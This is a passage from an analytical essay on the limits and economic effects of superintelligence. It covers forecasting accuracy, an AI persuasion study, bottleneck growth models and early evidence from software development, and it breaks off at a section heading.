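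The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy, shows how little room that could leave. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. If the event's true probability is p and the forecast is f, the expected score is:

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

On the right-hand side, p(1 − p) is the irreducible error and (f − p)² is the penalty for forecasting the wrong probability. For an event with a true probability of 0.7, the irreducible error is 0.21. Someone who forecasts 0.6 can expect a score of 0.22. A superintelligence that knew the exact probability would improve on that expected score by only 0.01.

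Such a small improvement can still be worth a lot of money. If traders think an event has a 60 per cent chance, a prediction market contract that pays a dollar if it happens would sell for 60 cents. A trader who knows the true chance is 70 per cent could bet a quarter of their money on each of a hundred such contracts, one after another, and would typically end up with nearly nine times what they started with. The profit would come from other traders, though, so the machine's owner would become richer without society necessarily gaining anything.

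Better information can also reduce the irreducible error. Suppose the event is an election victory, and 0.7 is the best estimate of its probability that anyone can make from published polls. A private survey of voters would change the estimate to 0.9 in half of such elections and to 0.5 in the other half. With the survey, the best expected score averages 0.17 instead of 0.21, an improvement four times as large as the one from reasoning perfectly about the polls. Even if people already infer nearly all they can from the facts they have, there may be much more they could find out.

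### Chaos

Better information helps much less in a chaotic system, where tiny errors grow until they make the forecast useless. Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Measuring today's weather a thousand times more accurately would extend the useful forecast by only about 20 days, because ten doublings make an error about a thousand times larger. Measuring it a million times more accurately would add about 40 days.

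The real atmosphere is harder to predict than this, because errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large weather systems. Each improvement in measurement therefore extends the forecast by less than the one before. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, weather forecasts become random about 15 days ahead.

Chaos is less of an obstacle to control than to prediction. Nobody can predict which way a broom balanced on someone's palm will be leaning in a minute, but a practised person can keep it upright by correcting each wobble as it starts. A machine with fast sensors and reactions might manage an unstable process in the same way, without forecasting it far ahead. Whether it could steer an epidemic or an economy would depend on how quickly it could measure what was happening and how quickly its corrections took effect.

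### Limits on any machine

Genewein and colleagues argue that six kinds of limit would apply even to a superintelligence, including uncertainty about the present state of the world.

| Limit | What it restricts |
|---|---|
| Physics | How fast signals travel, how much energy computation needs, how much information fits into a given space |
| Real time | Experiments that no simulation can replace, for example on organisms or societies |
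| Physical manipulation | What anyone can build with finite space and energy, and how quickly |
| Observability | How well anyone can predict or control things with incomplete knowledge and imprecise measurements |
| Complexity | Problems that would take an impractical amount of computation to solve |
| Logic | Questions that no general procedure can answer, such as whether any given program will eventually stop |

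They warn that it is hard to tell from these limits whether a superintelligence could achieve a particular feat, such as curing ageing or simulating a whole human brain. A limit rules out a feat only if every way of achieving it runs into that limit. Finding the shortest possible delivery route through thousands of towns may take an impractical amount of computation, but a route that is one per cent longer can be much easier to find and saves almost as much fuel. Genewein and colleagues point out that complexity limits often describe the worst case, and approximate solutions often work well with far less computation. The limits of logic are similar. No procedure can tell for every program whether it will stop, but engineers can prove the answer for many of the programs they use.

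Real time may be the most important of the six for medicine. Kelly uses "thinkism" to mean the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that cells take time to grow and react, and that even physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

How much this would slow a superintelligence depends on facts nobody knows yet. For example, a trial of a drug that may add ten years to people's lives will take decades if researchers have to wait to see when people die, however clever the trial's designer. The trial can take six months if a blood test at that point reliably predicts the result. Whether such a test is possible depends on human biology and can't be determined from the general limits in the table.

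Kelly adds that a simulation can run faster than the real thing only by leaving something out. That is true, but the missing details may not matter. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead without simulating every rock on the Moon.

### Forecasting

Narayanan and Kapoor named two tasks that could test their view: forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, and persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at either task.

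AI has improved quickly at forecasting since then. *AI forecasting in 2026* compares scores from October 2025 on ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, had a Brier score of 0.081, and the AI model GPT-4.5 had 0.101 (lower is better). In February, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) still had its professional forecasters ahead of AI and projected that AI could overtake them by mid-2027. By July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a probable tie. For the first time, an AI system had ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction platforms.

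On 5 September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants. Other AIs came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. In the summer of the previous year, one of the better bots had finished 37th. Hindustan Times reports that entrants had to predict, for example, the price of Brent crude oil and whether an American state or EU country would restrict data-centre construction. Jeffrey Liang built the winning system in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars.

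*AI is not normal technology*, a critical reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, describes their predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already false or soon to be. That is premature for forecasting, because the Cup covered more than geopolitics and its forecasts reached only four months ahead. Its human entrants were also not necessarily the best in the world, and the prediction was mainly about teams.

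The Cup is also short, with about fifty questions according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Suppose two people forecast fifty unrelated events, each with a true probability of 0.7. One always says 0.7 and the other always says 0.6. The worse forecaster will get the better Brier score about 22 per cent of the time. The better one would need more than 200 questions to have a 95 per cent chance of winning. If people are near the irreducible error, any advantage AI has must be about this small, and one Cup cannot reliably detect it.

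Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, likens these successes to "exhibition results". The writer thinks AI generally has worse judgment than a person but can do a week's research in half an hour. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one Cup question. Its advantage came from finding more information, as with the private survey in the election example, so people could still be nearly as good as possible at interpreting the information they have.

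Nobody knows how far even the best forecasters are from the limit of what can be predicted. In a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues, cited by Hindustan Times, superforecasters distinguished events that would happen from those that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. Someone who had studied only ordinary forecasters might have thought much of their error was impossible to reduce.

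The questions in these contests are also less useful than the ones governments most need answered, such as how a change in police funding would affect crime. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on such conditional questions about a year earlier and found that it did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts consulted for the post thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on conditional questions.

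### Persuasion

The evidence on persuasion is more thorough. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell people whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

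| Human persuaders | Shift compared with control, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the topics themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them came back for about eight hours of coaching, with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. After this coaching, they still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

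The AI lost this lead when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a debater. It normally wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters had averaged 54 words in about 95 seconds. Under these limits, it only tied with the coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims accounted for most of the variation in persuasiveness, and inaccurate claims seemed to work about as well as accurate ones.

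The AI was therefore no more persuasive than a well-prepared person when limited to the same pace. We would expect this if expert debaters were near the limit of persuasiveness, but the two could also tie well below that limit. At full speed, however, the AI had plenty of room to do better than the experts.

It is less clear how this bears on Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because people who change their minds about a policy are not acting against their own interests. The fourth experiment comes closer to testing it. People received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI gave 21.3 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to professional canvassers gave 6.6 pence more. The canvassers came from a firm that had seven years' experience of raising money for the charity. But £1 is a small sacrifice, and a donor may sincerely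 want to help children. In these experiments, human persuaders also lacked some simple tools that the prediction allows people to use. For example, they could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on participants' opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. Hackenburg and colleagues add that it is hard to get 14 minutes of someone's attention outside a paid study, and that the number of people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is. An AI that can hold millions of conversations at once may therefore gain more influence from their number than from its skill in each one.

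### Copies, speed and memory

Smith answers Chollet along the same lines. He argues that even if machines never think much more deeply than the cleverest people, they could greatly increase productivity by combining human-like intelligence with what computers already do well. Smith thinks superintelligence has in some sense already arrived, but his argument does not depend on that. He describes three ways the increase in productivity could happen.

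People can manufacture intelligence, which Smith calls "smart matter". A country cannot quickly raise more workers, but it can use part of its output to build data centres and robots, giving each person more and more machines to direct. This matters even if the machines are no better than people. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the company FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Even if FutureSearch's forecasts were no more accurate, a hospital or town council could afford them for decisions it would never have taken to a superforecaster.

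Machines might also gather practical knowledge that nobody has written down. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors for chipmaking equipment so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. Smith says nobody at Zeiss could explain the whole process, because it relies on a great many small tricks known to different employees. Similarly, Chinese companies have spent four decades learning to refine rare-earth metals cheaply. Smith imagines an American refinery that records its workers and equipment with cameras and sensors, then has AI suggest small changes to test, one after another. This might save years of trial and error, but the refinery would still have to run each test, so progress would depend on how long a batch took to process.

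Smith suggests that machines could use regularities too complicated for any person to understand or explain, which he calls "cloud laws". In his example, researchers spent decades looking for simple rules behind language and made little progress, but language models now write fluently even though nobody fully understands how. He wonders whether economies, plasmas and turbulent air have similar regularities. If they do, some of the error that now looks irreducible comes from patterns people haven't been able to see, which would undermine Narayanan and Kapoor's position. But this is speculation, and because people evolved to learn language, success with it is weak evidence that machines could do the same with turbulence.

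Genewein and colleagues list the technical advantages that make such possibilities plausible. Digital systems can take in and produce information faster than people, think faster or along many lines at once, and hold far more in memory. They can move from one computer to another. People can copy them exactly, including everything they have learned, and the copies can share new experience directly. A hospital has to train each surgeon separately, but a company that teaches one AI system its accounting rules can have a thousand trained copies the same afternoon. All these advantages increase as computing power grows.

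Chollet replies that people can already gain much the same benefits from computers, and that groups of people can approach an AI's scientific ability. But Smith points out that members of a group can combine their knowledge only by putting it into words the others can follow. A superintelligence may also consist of millions of copies, so the whole group could still be impressive even if there were a limit on how deeply one copy could think.

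The benefit of the extra copies depends on the task. Suppose each independent attempt at a problem has a one in a thousand chance of success, and anyone can recognise a correct answer. With 5,000 attempts, at least one will succeed more than 99 per cent of the time. Proving a theorem or fixing a program can work this way. Now suppose the copies are estimating next year's inflation, and half of each one's squared error comes from a mistake they all share. Averaging a hundred estimates cuts the squared error almost in half, but averaging a million barely improves on that because the shared mistake remains.

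## Would the rest of the economy hold a superintelligence back?

Even a superintelligence that was far better than people at every kind of thinking would depend on the rest of the economy to turn its ideas into houses, medicines and meals. In the 1960s the economist William Baumol noticed that when some industries become more productive much faster than others, the slow ones take up a growing share of spending. Aghion, Jones and Jones apply this observation to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They argue that growth depends less on what an economy already does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve", and that a superintelligence would not necessarily change this.

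Computers have followed Baumol's pattern so far. Machine arithmetic has become about a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War, yet economic growth has not sped up. In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Charles Jones (2025) adds that the share of American output going to computers fell from about 3 per cent to 2 per cent over 25 years, even as computers spread everywhere, because their price fell faster than their number rose.

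### The bottleneck formula

Suppose AI speeds up a share s of an economy's work by a factor A and leaves the rest as it was. Each unit of output then needs s/A + 1 − s as much work as before. If output was 1 to begin with, it becomes:

Y = 1/(s/A + 1 − s)

| Share of work sped up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Unlimited speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.3 | 1.37 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| s = 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
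| s = 1 | 10 | 100 | no ceiling |

When AI affects only 30 per cent of the work, making that work infinitely fast instead of ten times faster raises output by about 4 per cent. A superintelligence could therefore have an unimpressive effect even if its thinking had no limit, because a much weaker system would already have brought nearly all the gain. Extending AI to more kinds of work matters far more, because it raises the limit on how much output can grow.

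American history seems to fit this. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over a new task, 87 per cent of the growth in business productivity up to 2023 would have disappeared. The figure is rough, because the paper is a preliminary draft and they asked ChatGPT when each task was automated. Under a more cautious assumption about how tasks fit together, the loss is still at least 57 per cent.

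### What the formula assumes

If a machine took over all the cooking, at no cost, in a restaurant with three cooks and seven waiters, the cooks could become waiters. Ten people would then serve tables instead of seven, and the restaurant could serve 1.43 times as many meals, as the formula predicts for s = 0.3. If the cooks could not or would not wait tables, the restaurant would serve no more meals than before.

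The formula therefore assumes that freed workers move to the bottleneck and do the work there as well as anyone. It also assumes that every meal needs the same amount of table service. But customers might accept less service in exchange for cheaper food, and the restaurant could then grow further.

Economists measure this flexibility by the elasticity of substitution, σ. When one kind of task becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to another, people use about σ per cent more of it relative to the other. At σ = 0, they always use the two in the same proportions. If σ is below 1, tasks are "weak links", so total output stays finite even with an infinite supply of some of them. If σ is 1 or more, total output can grow without limit as the supply of those tasks grows.

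In Jones and Tonetti's model, making a group of tasks free multiplies output by (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)) if no workers change tasks. Here s is those tasks' previous share of total costs, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If everyone who did those tasks can move to the remaining ones, the exponent rises to 1/(1 − σ).

| σ | 30% of tasks free, workers stay | 30% free, workers move | 90% free, workers stay | 90% free, workers move |
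|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.43 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.17 | 1.66 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 1.43 | 2.04 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.75 | 2.9 | 4.2 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The results range from no gain to a ten-thousandfold one, so any claim that bottlenecks will hold AI back depends on its assumptions about σ and about where workers go. Jones and Tonetti mostly use σ = 0.3 and keep workers in place. Software makes up about 2 per cent of the American economy, and on these assumptions making it free and unlimited would raise output by less than 1 per cent. They then suppose that AI does the cognitive half of all paid work, which accounts for about a third of the economy's costs, with infinite productivity. They put the gain at 18 per cent, though their formula gives closer to 19.

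That gain is strikingly small, largely because the model assumes that the displaced office workers do nothing else. If they all moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the same model would give a gain of about 48 per cent. Many accountants would make poor electricians, at least at first, so the actual gain would probably fall between the two figures. The value of σ is also uncertain, because economists estimate it from modest changes in prices, and nobody has seen how people would respond if a third of everything became free.

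### What stays slow

Kelly's complaint about "thinkism" concerns experiments that need real time. How much they limit the economy depends on whether they cause a delay or a shortage. Suppose a drug spends two years in the laboratory and eight in clinical trials. If AI cuts the laboratory stage to nothing, the first new drug still takes eight years. But if hospitals can run many trials at once, AI could supply a hundred candidates in the first year, and all the successful ones would reach patients together. The trials would delay the benefit but not reduce it. A shortage of volunteers or trained nurses would reduce the benefit, because most of the candidates would have to wait for a trial. Kelly's argument is therefore strong against a Singularity that takes weeks, but much weaker against a transformation within a generation.

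A construction project faces several obstacles, one after another. A hospital wing might take six months to design, 12 months to get planning approval and 18 months to build. Instant design would cut the total from 36 months to 30. If robots then halved the building time, the project would still take 21 months, and planning approval would account for more than half of them.

The economist Eli Dourado thinks that obstacles like planning will stop AI from revolutionising growth. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* cites him on housing, energy, transport and healthcare, where regulation and complicated physical work hold back progress. These sectors make up more than a third of the American economy. If they never improved and everything else became free, output could rise to only about three times its present level under the basic formula.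 The essay gives the example of London, which still pays people to drive its Underground trains although the technology to replace them, at least in part, has existed for decades. AI might even lengthen planning delays, because someone who dislikes a planned building can now produce a long, well-written objection in five minutes, and an official has to answer it.

Legal liability also slows AI down, by making people check its work. Suppose a doctor needs half an hour to reach a diagnosis, and an AI needs a second. If the doctor must still sign the result, and takes ten minutes to check it, diagnosis becomes at most three times faster, however good the AI is. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), a model of rapid AI adoption, assumes that AI could eventually do 60 per cent of tasks, but that checking, liability and the difficulty of fitting AI into existing systems reduce this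 to 48 per cent. Neither figure is a measurement. In the basic formula, the reduction would lower the ceiling from 2.5 to 1.9.

Tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot write down, is another obstacle, as it was for the mirror-makers at Zeiss. The Gradient's essay argues that AI may have to learn this knowledge on the job, and that few people would let it practise on a multinational company or a child learning to swim.

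The slow pace at which organisations change could also hold a superintelligence back. This is central to Narayanan and Kapoor's case that AI is a normal technology. They distinguish inventing a method from building products on it, and both of these from the slow process of adopting the products and reorganising work around them. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came when they redesigned the whole factory, and electricity had little visible effect on productivity figures for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station. Carl-Benedikt Frey, an economist and historian at Oxford, gives a recent example in the World Economic Forum's *An Oxford professor on AI's potential for humanity*. Because universities reward frequent publication, academics have used AI to take on more projects and have spread their attention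 more thinly, which makes breakthroughs less likely.

Forecasters seem to take such delays seriously. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but American economic growth of only 2.5 per cent a year, half a percentage point above the usual forecasts.

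### How the limits loosen

These examples all treat the bottlenecks as fixed, but a superintelligence could work on removing them. In his influential essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asks how much one more unit of intelligence adds when everything else stays the same, as economists ask about land or labour. An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing from more pilots. He lists five things that can limit intelligence in the same way: the speed of the outside world, a lack of data, problems too complex to predict, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics.

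Amodei expects these limits to slow progress a lot at first, and all but the last to loosen over time. Researchers might find ways to learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from slower experiments on animals. Better drugs would need smaller trials, because a large effect can be detected in fewer patients. Governments might speed up approval, or companies might move to countries that had already done so. He thinks AI could bring fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology within five to ten years. Dourado would expect much slower progress, though even Amodei's estimate is far below what the speed of the machines alone would suggest.

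A more effective drug can be tested in a smaller trial. Detecting an effect twice as large with the same confidence takes about a quarter as many patients, and an effect four times as large takes about a sixteenth. But this only helps if such drugs are possible, and it doesn't shorten the wait for side effects that take ten years to appear.

Aghion and colleagues describe both possibilities. In one version of their model, a superintelligence keeps finding better ways to do physical work, and output takes off along with its intelligence. In another, productivity in physical work has a maximum that no amount of thought can raise. The laws of thermodynamics, for example, limit the share of its heat that a power station can turn into electricity. Such limits are real, but most of the obstacles above, such as the year of planning for a hospital wing, are not set by laws of nature.

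Human rules and habits may be the most durable obstacles. A superintelligence might design an excellent planning system, but a parliament would still need to adopt it, and the people who benefit from the old system would have votes. Some tasks will also stay with people because people want them to. Jones notes in his talk that a phone can beat the world's best chess player, yet chess played by humans has never been more popular. No increase in ability would remove that bottleneck, because the audience pays to watch a human. But a shortage of chess players wouldn't limit the supply of food or medicine, so such tasks might take a growing share of spending while doing little to hold back the supply of other things.

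### The case for explosive growth

If AI and robots could replace people in every task, the limit on growth would disappear. Today, adding machines brings smaller and smaller gains because people have to operate them and the number of workers grows slowly. Robots that could do all the work, including building more robots, would end the shortage of workers.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, people initially invest 20 per cent of output, 5 per cent of equipment wears out each year, and the stock of equipment is worth two and a half years of output. Suppose, with these values, that robots now do everything. A stock worth 100 produces 40 a year, of which 8 goes into new robots and 5 of that replaces worn-out ones, so the stock grows by 3 per cent a year. If better designs double what each robot produces, the stock grows by 11 per cent a year. If they double it again, the stock grows by 27 per cent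 a year and doubles in about three years. Each design improvement raises the growth rate permanently, whereas in an ordinary economy it would raise the level of output but speed up growth only temporarily.

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews models of this kind and finds the result robust. Fully automating production would raise growth dramatically even if AI did no research. If AI also invents things, growth speeds up further, because any number of robots can use the same idea. With existing knowledge, doubling both workers and machines roughly doubles output. The extra workers also produce new knowledge, so output more than doubles. This process is slow with human workers because richer societies do not have proportionately more children, but they could build proportionately more AI.

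In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) consider whether growth could become about ten times as fast, a change comparable to the Industrial Revolution. They examine nine counterarguments, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and conclude that none decisively rules it out. But they think high confidence would be a mistake. Nobody knows how strictly governments will regulate AI, how quickly people can add to energy supplies and capital (land is even harder to add), or how much superhuman ability is worth.

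More recent models disagree mainly about timing. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple simulation in which AI takes over all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. Infinite output is impossible, so the result is best read as meaning that growth would speed up until something outside the model stopped it. The result still holds with bottlenecks if automation is fast enough.

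Jones and Tonetti project a much slower acceleration based on historical rates. If machines keep improving and taking over tasks at the rate typical of American business, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than on the old trend. If every industry instead behaves like the computer industry, growth approaches 10 per cent a year by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In the slower case, whether such tasks exist makes almost no visible difference for 75 years, so people living through it could not tell which of the two futures to expect.

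Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement to weak links, which economists regard as a serious constraint. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, on the view that automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to imagine. That objection has some force, because the record of American business since 1950 contains no superintelligence, and a system that could outperform an entire research field at designing robots would be a reason to expect the pattern to change. The record is better evidence about laws, habits and organisations, which would still exist.

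### Ordinary, explosive, or nothing at all

| Assumptions | Likely result |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up a minority of the work, tasks are weak links, and organisations take decades to adapt | A large but ordinary technology |
| AI and robots do nearly everything, but some essential tasks always need people | A very large rise in output, after which growth falls to the pace at which the remaining tasks improve |
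| AI and robots do every essential task, including making more of themselves | Explosive growth until energy, land or another natural limit stops it |
| Tasks can easily replace one another (σ of 1 or more) and AI does enough of them | Explosive growth is possible even though people still do some of the work |

In the first row, a gain of 1.43 times spread over thirty years would add about 1.2 percentage points to annual growth. People would notice, but their earlier expectations would still be a fair guide. The second row includes much larger gains than its wording suggests. If 5 per cent of the work always needed people, the basic formula would cap output at 20 times its present level. That is roughly how much American income per person has grown since the 1870s, at about 2 per cent a year. Whether such a gain would count as a Singularity depends on how quickly it happened.

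A superintelligence could remain in the first row only if it failed to make robots good and cheap, or if laws and customs kept people in most jobs regardless. Either is possible, and societies could choose the second. But a system that excelled at nearly all kinds of thinking would put constant pressure on both conditions, because removing any remaining bottleneck would be very profitable.

No case in the earlier table leaves society unchanged. Even in the harshest one, where output does not rise at all, at least 30 per cent of the work no longer needs people. The restaurant serves the same number of meals, but three cooks have lost their jobs. Output is also a poor measure of some of the things people care about most. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), which accepts the weak-link argument, suggests that better health could matter more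 to people than any effect on growth. If AI research gave the average person several more decades of healthy life, then pensions, careers and families would all have to change, whatever happened to national income.

Weak links also do not protect against harm. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that they delay the benefits of AI, because nearly every link must improve before output rises much, but may make the dangers arrive sooner, because breaking one link can be enough to cause harm. A system that was superhuman only at writing software might add very little to national output, but a malicious user could still bring down the financial system with it.

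## What have superhuman systems changed so far?

In 2026 several writers claimed that superintelligence had already arrived and that little had changed. The investor Clifford Sosin wrote that most people had probably missed it because it "turned out to be kind of incremental". He suggested talking for an hour to Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, then to your ten smartest friends, and asking which is smarter. Noah Smith quoted him on Noahpinion and agreed that superintelligence, or something like it, is here, but noted that people still drive to work, sit at a computer and collect their pay. Ruxandra Teslo, who writes about science policy, found the world "weirdly unchanged". A man at a conference told her that if he had seen today's AI a few years ago, he would have expected much faster economic growth by now.

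If they are right, we already have an example of superintelligence without a Singularity, at least so far. According to Sébastien in *The limit of intelligence is contact with reality*, even Sosin expects the effects to match those of the Industrial Revolution, though not overnight.

### Superhuman at what?

Smith reports that an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem about when certain algebraic functions can be reversed, and that the mathematician Terence Tao used AI to help him understand the solution. Genewein and colleagues list further results from 2026, including a proof that a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, can produce infinite values in a finite time, and a computer-checkable proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. They also mention refutations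 of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a common assumption about how hard some problems are for computers, but call these only candidates. In software, AI found nearly a thousand flaws in the core of the Linux operating system that would let a user gain unauthorized powers, and drafted repairs.

These results differ in how much they matter to other people. Engineers designed aircraft with the Navier–Stokes equations for decades without knowing whether the equations could break down in this way, and they can continue to do so. A flaw in Linux matters immediately to everyone who runs a Linux server. Genewein and colleagues add that the most impressive results still require very expensive computing, which means few people can use AI this way yet.

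None of this amounts to superintelligence by DeepMind's definition. Sosin compares a machine with ten people for about ten hours in total. DeepMind compares it with 200,000 years of expert labour, or about 400 million working hours, and requires the machine to outperform the experts on virtually every kind of task. Conversation is also a poor test of ability. Smith says Tao sounds superhuman when discussing mathematics, but like any fairly clever person when discussing where to get lunch.

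Genewein and colleagues describe current models as already superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to count even as human-level. This is more accurate than regarding them as narrow AI, as most experts still do according to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026). The paper defines narrow AI as a system that performs a single function, but the same model can now write software, prove theorems and forecast elections.

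The systems of 2026 are therefore weak evidence about what a true superintelligence would do, but better evidence about how much society changes when machines become superhuman at some things and people still do the rest.

### Chess and Go

Games offer the longest record. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players of his generation, in 2016. Players' lives changed a good deal. They now train with programs that can find the mistakes in a game within seconds. Chess organisers stopped adjourning games overnight, since players could analyse the position with a computer, and they check players for hidden devices. Lee retired in 2019, partly because he felt that even the best human player would be weaker than the programs.

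People who don't play chess noticed almost nothing when programs became superhuman at it. These programs have affected society about as little as any superhuman system so far, but that is because chess is a game. Hardly anything outside chess depends on finding better chess moves. Tournaments can also ban machines and keep their audience, whereas a company that needs its accounts done has no such reason to ban them.

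Chess may be a better guide to how long people remain useful. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, on his blog thezvi, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz describes the stages. People beat programs at first. After programs became better than people, a person and a program working together could still beat a program alone for a short time, but now the person adds nothing. Mowshowitz thinks medical diagnosis is going through the same stages, and that doctors who reject the AI's opinion may already make the results worse. If so, the ten-minute check that limited diagnosis to three times its old speed would catch few mistakes, and hospitals would have good reason to push to remove it.

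### Writing software and shipping it

Among ordinary kinds of work, AI has advanced furthest in software. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study of more than 30 million contributions by some 160,000 programmers. By the end of 2024, programmers in the United States used AI to help write about a third of their new functions, the small units that make up a program.

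Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how much of this extra work reaches users. They combined public activity on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, with Microsoft's records of who used which AI tools. Their sample covers more than 100,000 developers between 2022 and 2026. They matched each adopter with someone who was similarly active in the same week a year earlier, because people who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately. The table gives their estimates for developers who adopted all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work unattended.

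| What they counted | Level compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at every stage, and again after release. In four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. A growing share of new apps found almost no users. The data cannot show whether the extra apps are poor or people need time to discover them. Demirer and colleagues cite a similar finding that language models tripled the number of new books released on Amazon between 2022 and 2025, while average quality fell. The study leaves out software that companies write for their own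 use, where the benefits could be larger.

The pattern is some of the first direct evidence for the weak-link argument. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows it, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assumed for tasks across the economy. Suppose writing code were half the cost of making software. At an elasticity of 0.25, the formula used for the whole economy implies that free and unlimited code would raise output by about 26 per cent if everyone else worked as before. If all the programmers moved to the remaining work and did it equally well, output would rise to about two and a half times its original level.

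That estimate describes a process in which people still do the later stages, so it doesn't show what would happen if a machine did them too. This has begun at one company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a software firm whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. Using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI. To allow for other trends, they compared these changes with those of colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months.

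The company approached its target in the tenth month. The announcement itself made little difference. Developers' output rose by about 12 per cent when they first used AI and kept growing with practice, reaching 1.5 times its old level under the strictest comparison. By the end, the company labelled about 90 per cent of its pull requests as written by AI. The number of finished changes roughly doubled when AI wrote nearly all the code, in a firm that placed no limit on how much AI its staff could use. He and colleagues think the firm's gains are closer to an upper bound than an average because the setting was so favourable. They also warn that the exact size of AI's effect is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt it.

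Each reviewer soon had twice as many pull requests to check. The company responded by handing much of the checking to machines, which were reviewing more of the code than people were within months of the announcement. The remaining human reviewers increasingly approved code without comment. Even so, developers reversed or repaired changes no more often than before. Problems may still appear later, since reviewing code is also how programmers learn what their colleagues have built. But review was the obvious bottleneck in this process, and systems far short of superintelligence had begun to ease it in under a year.

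### Jobs and output

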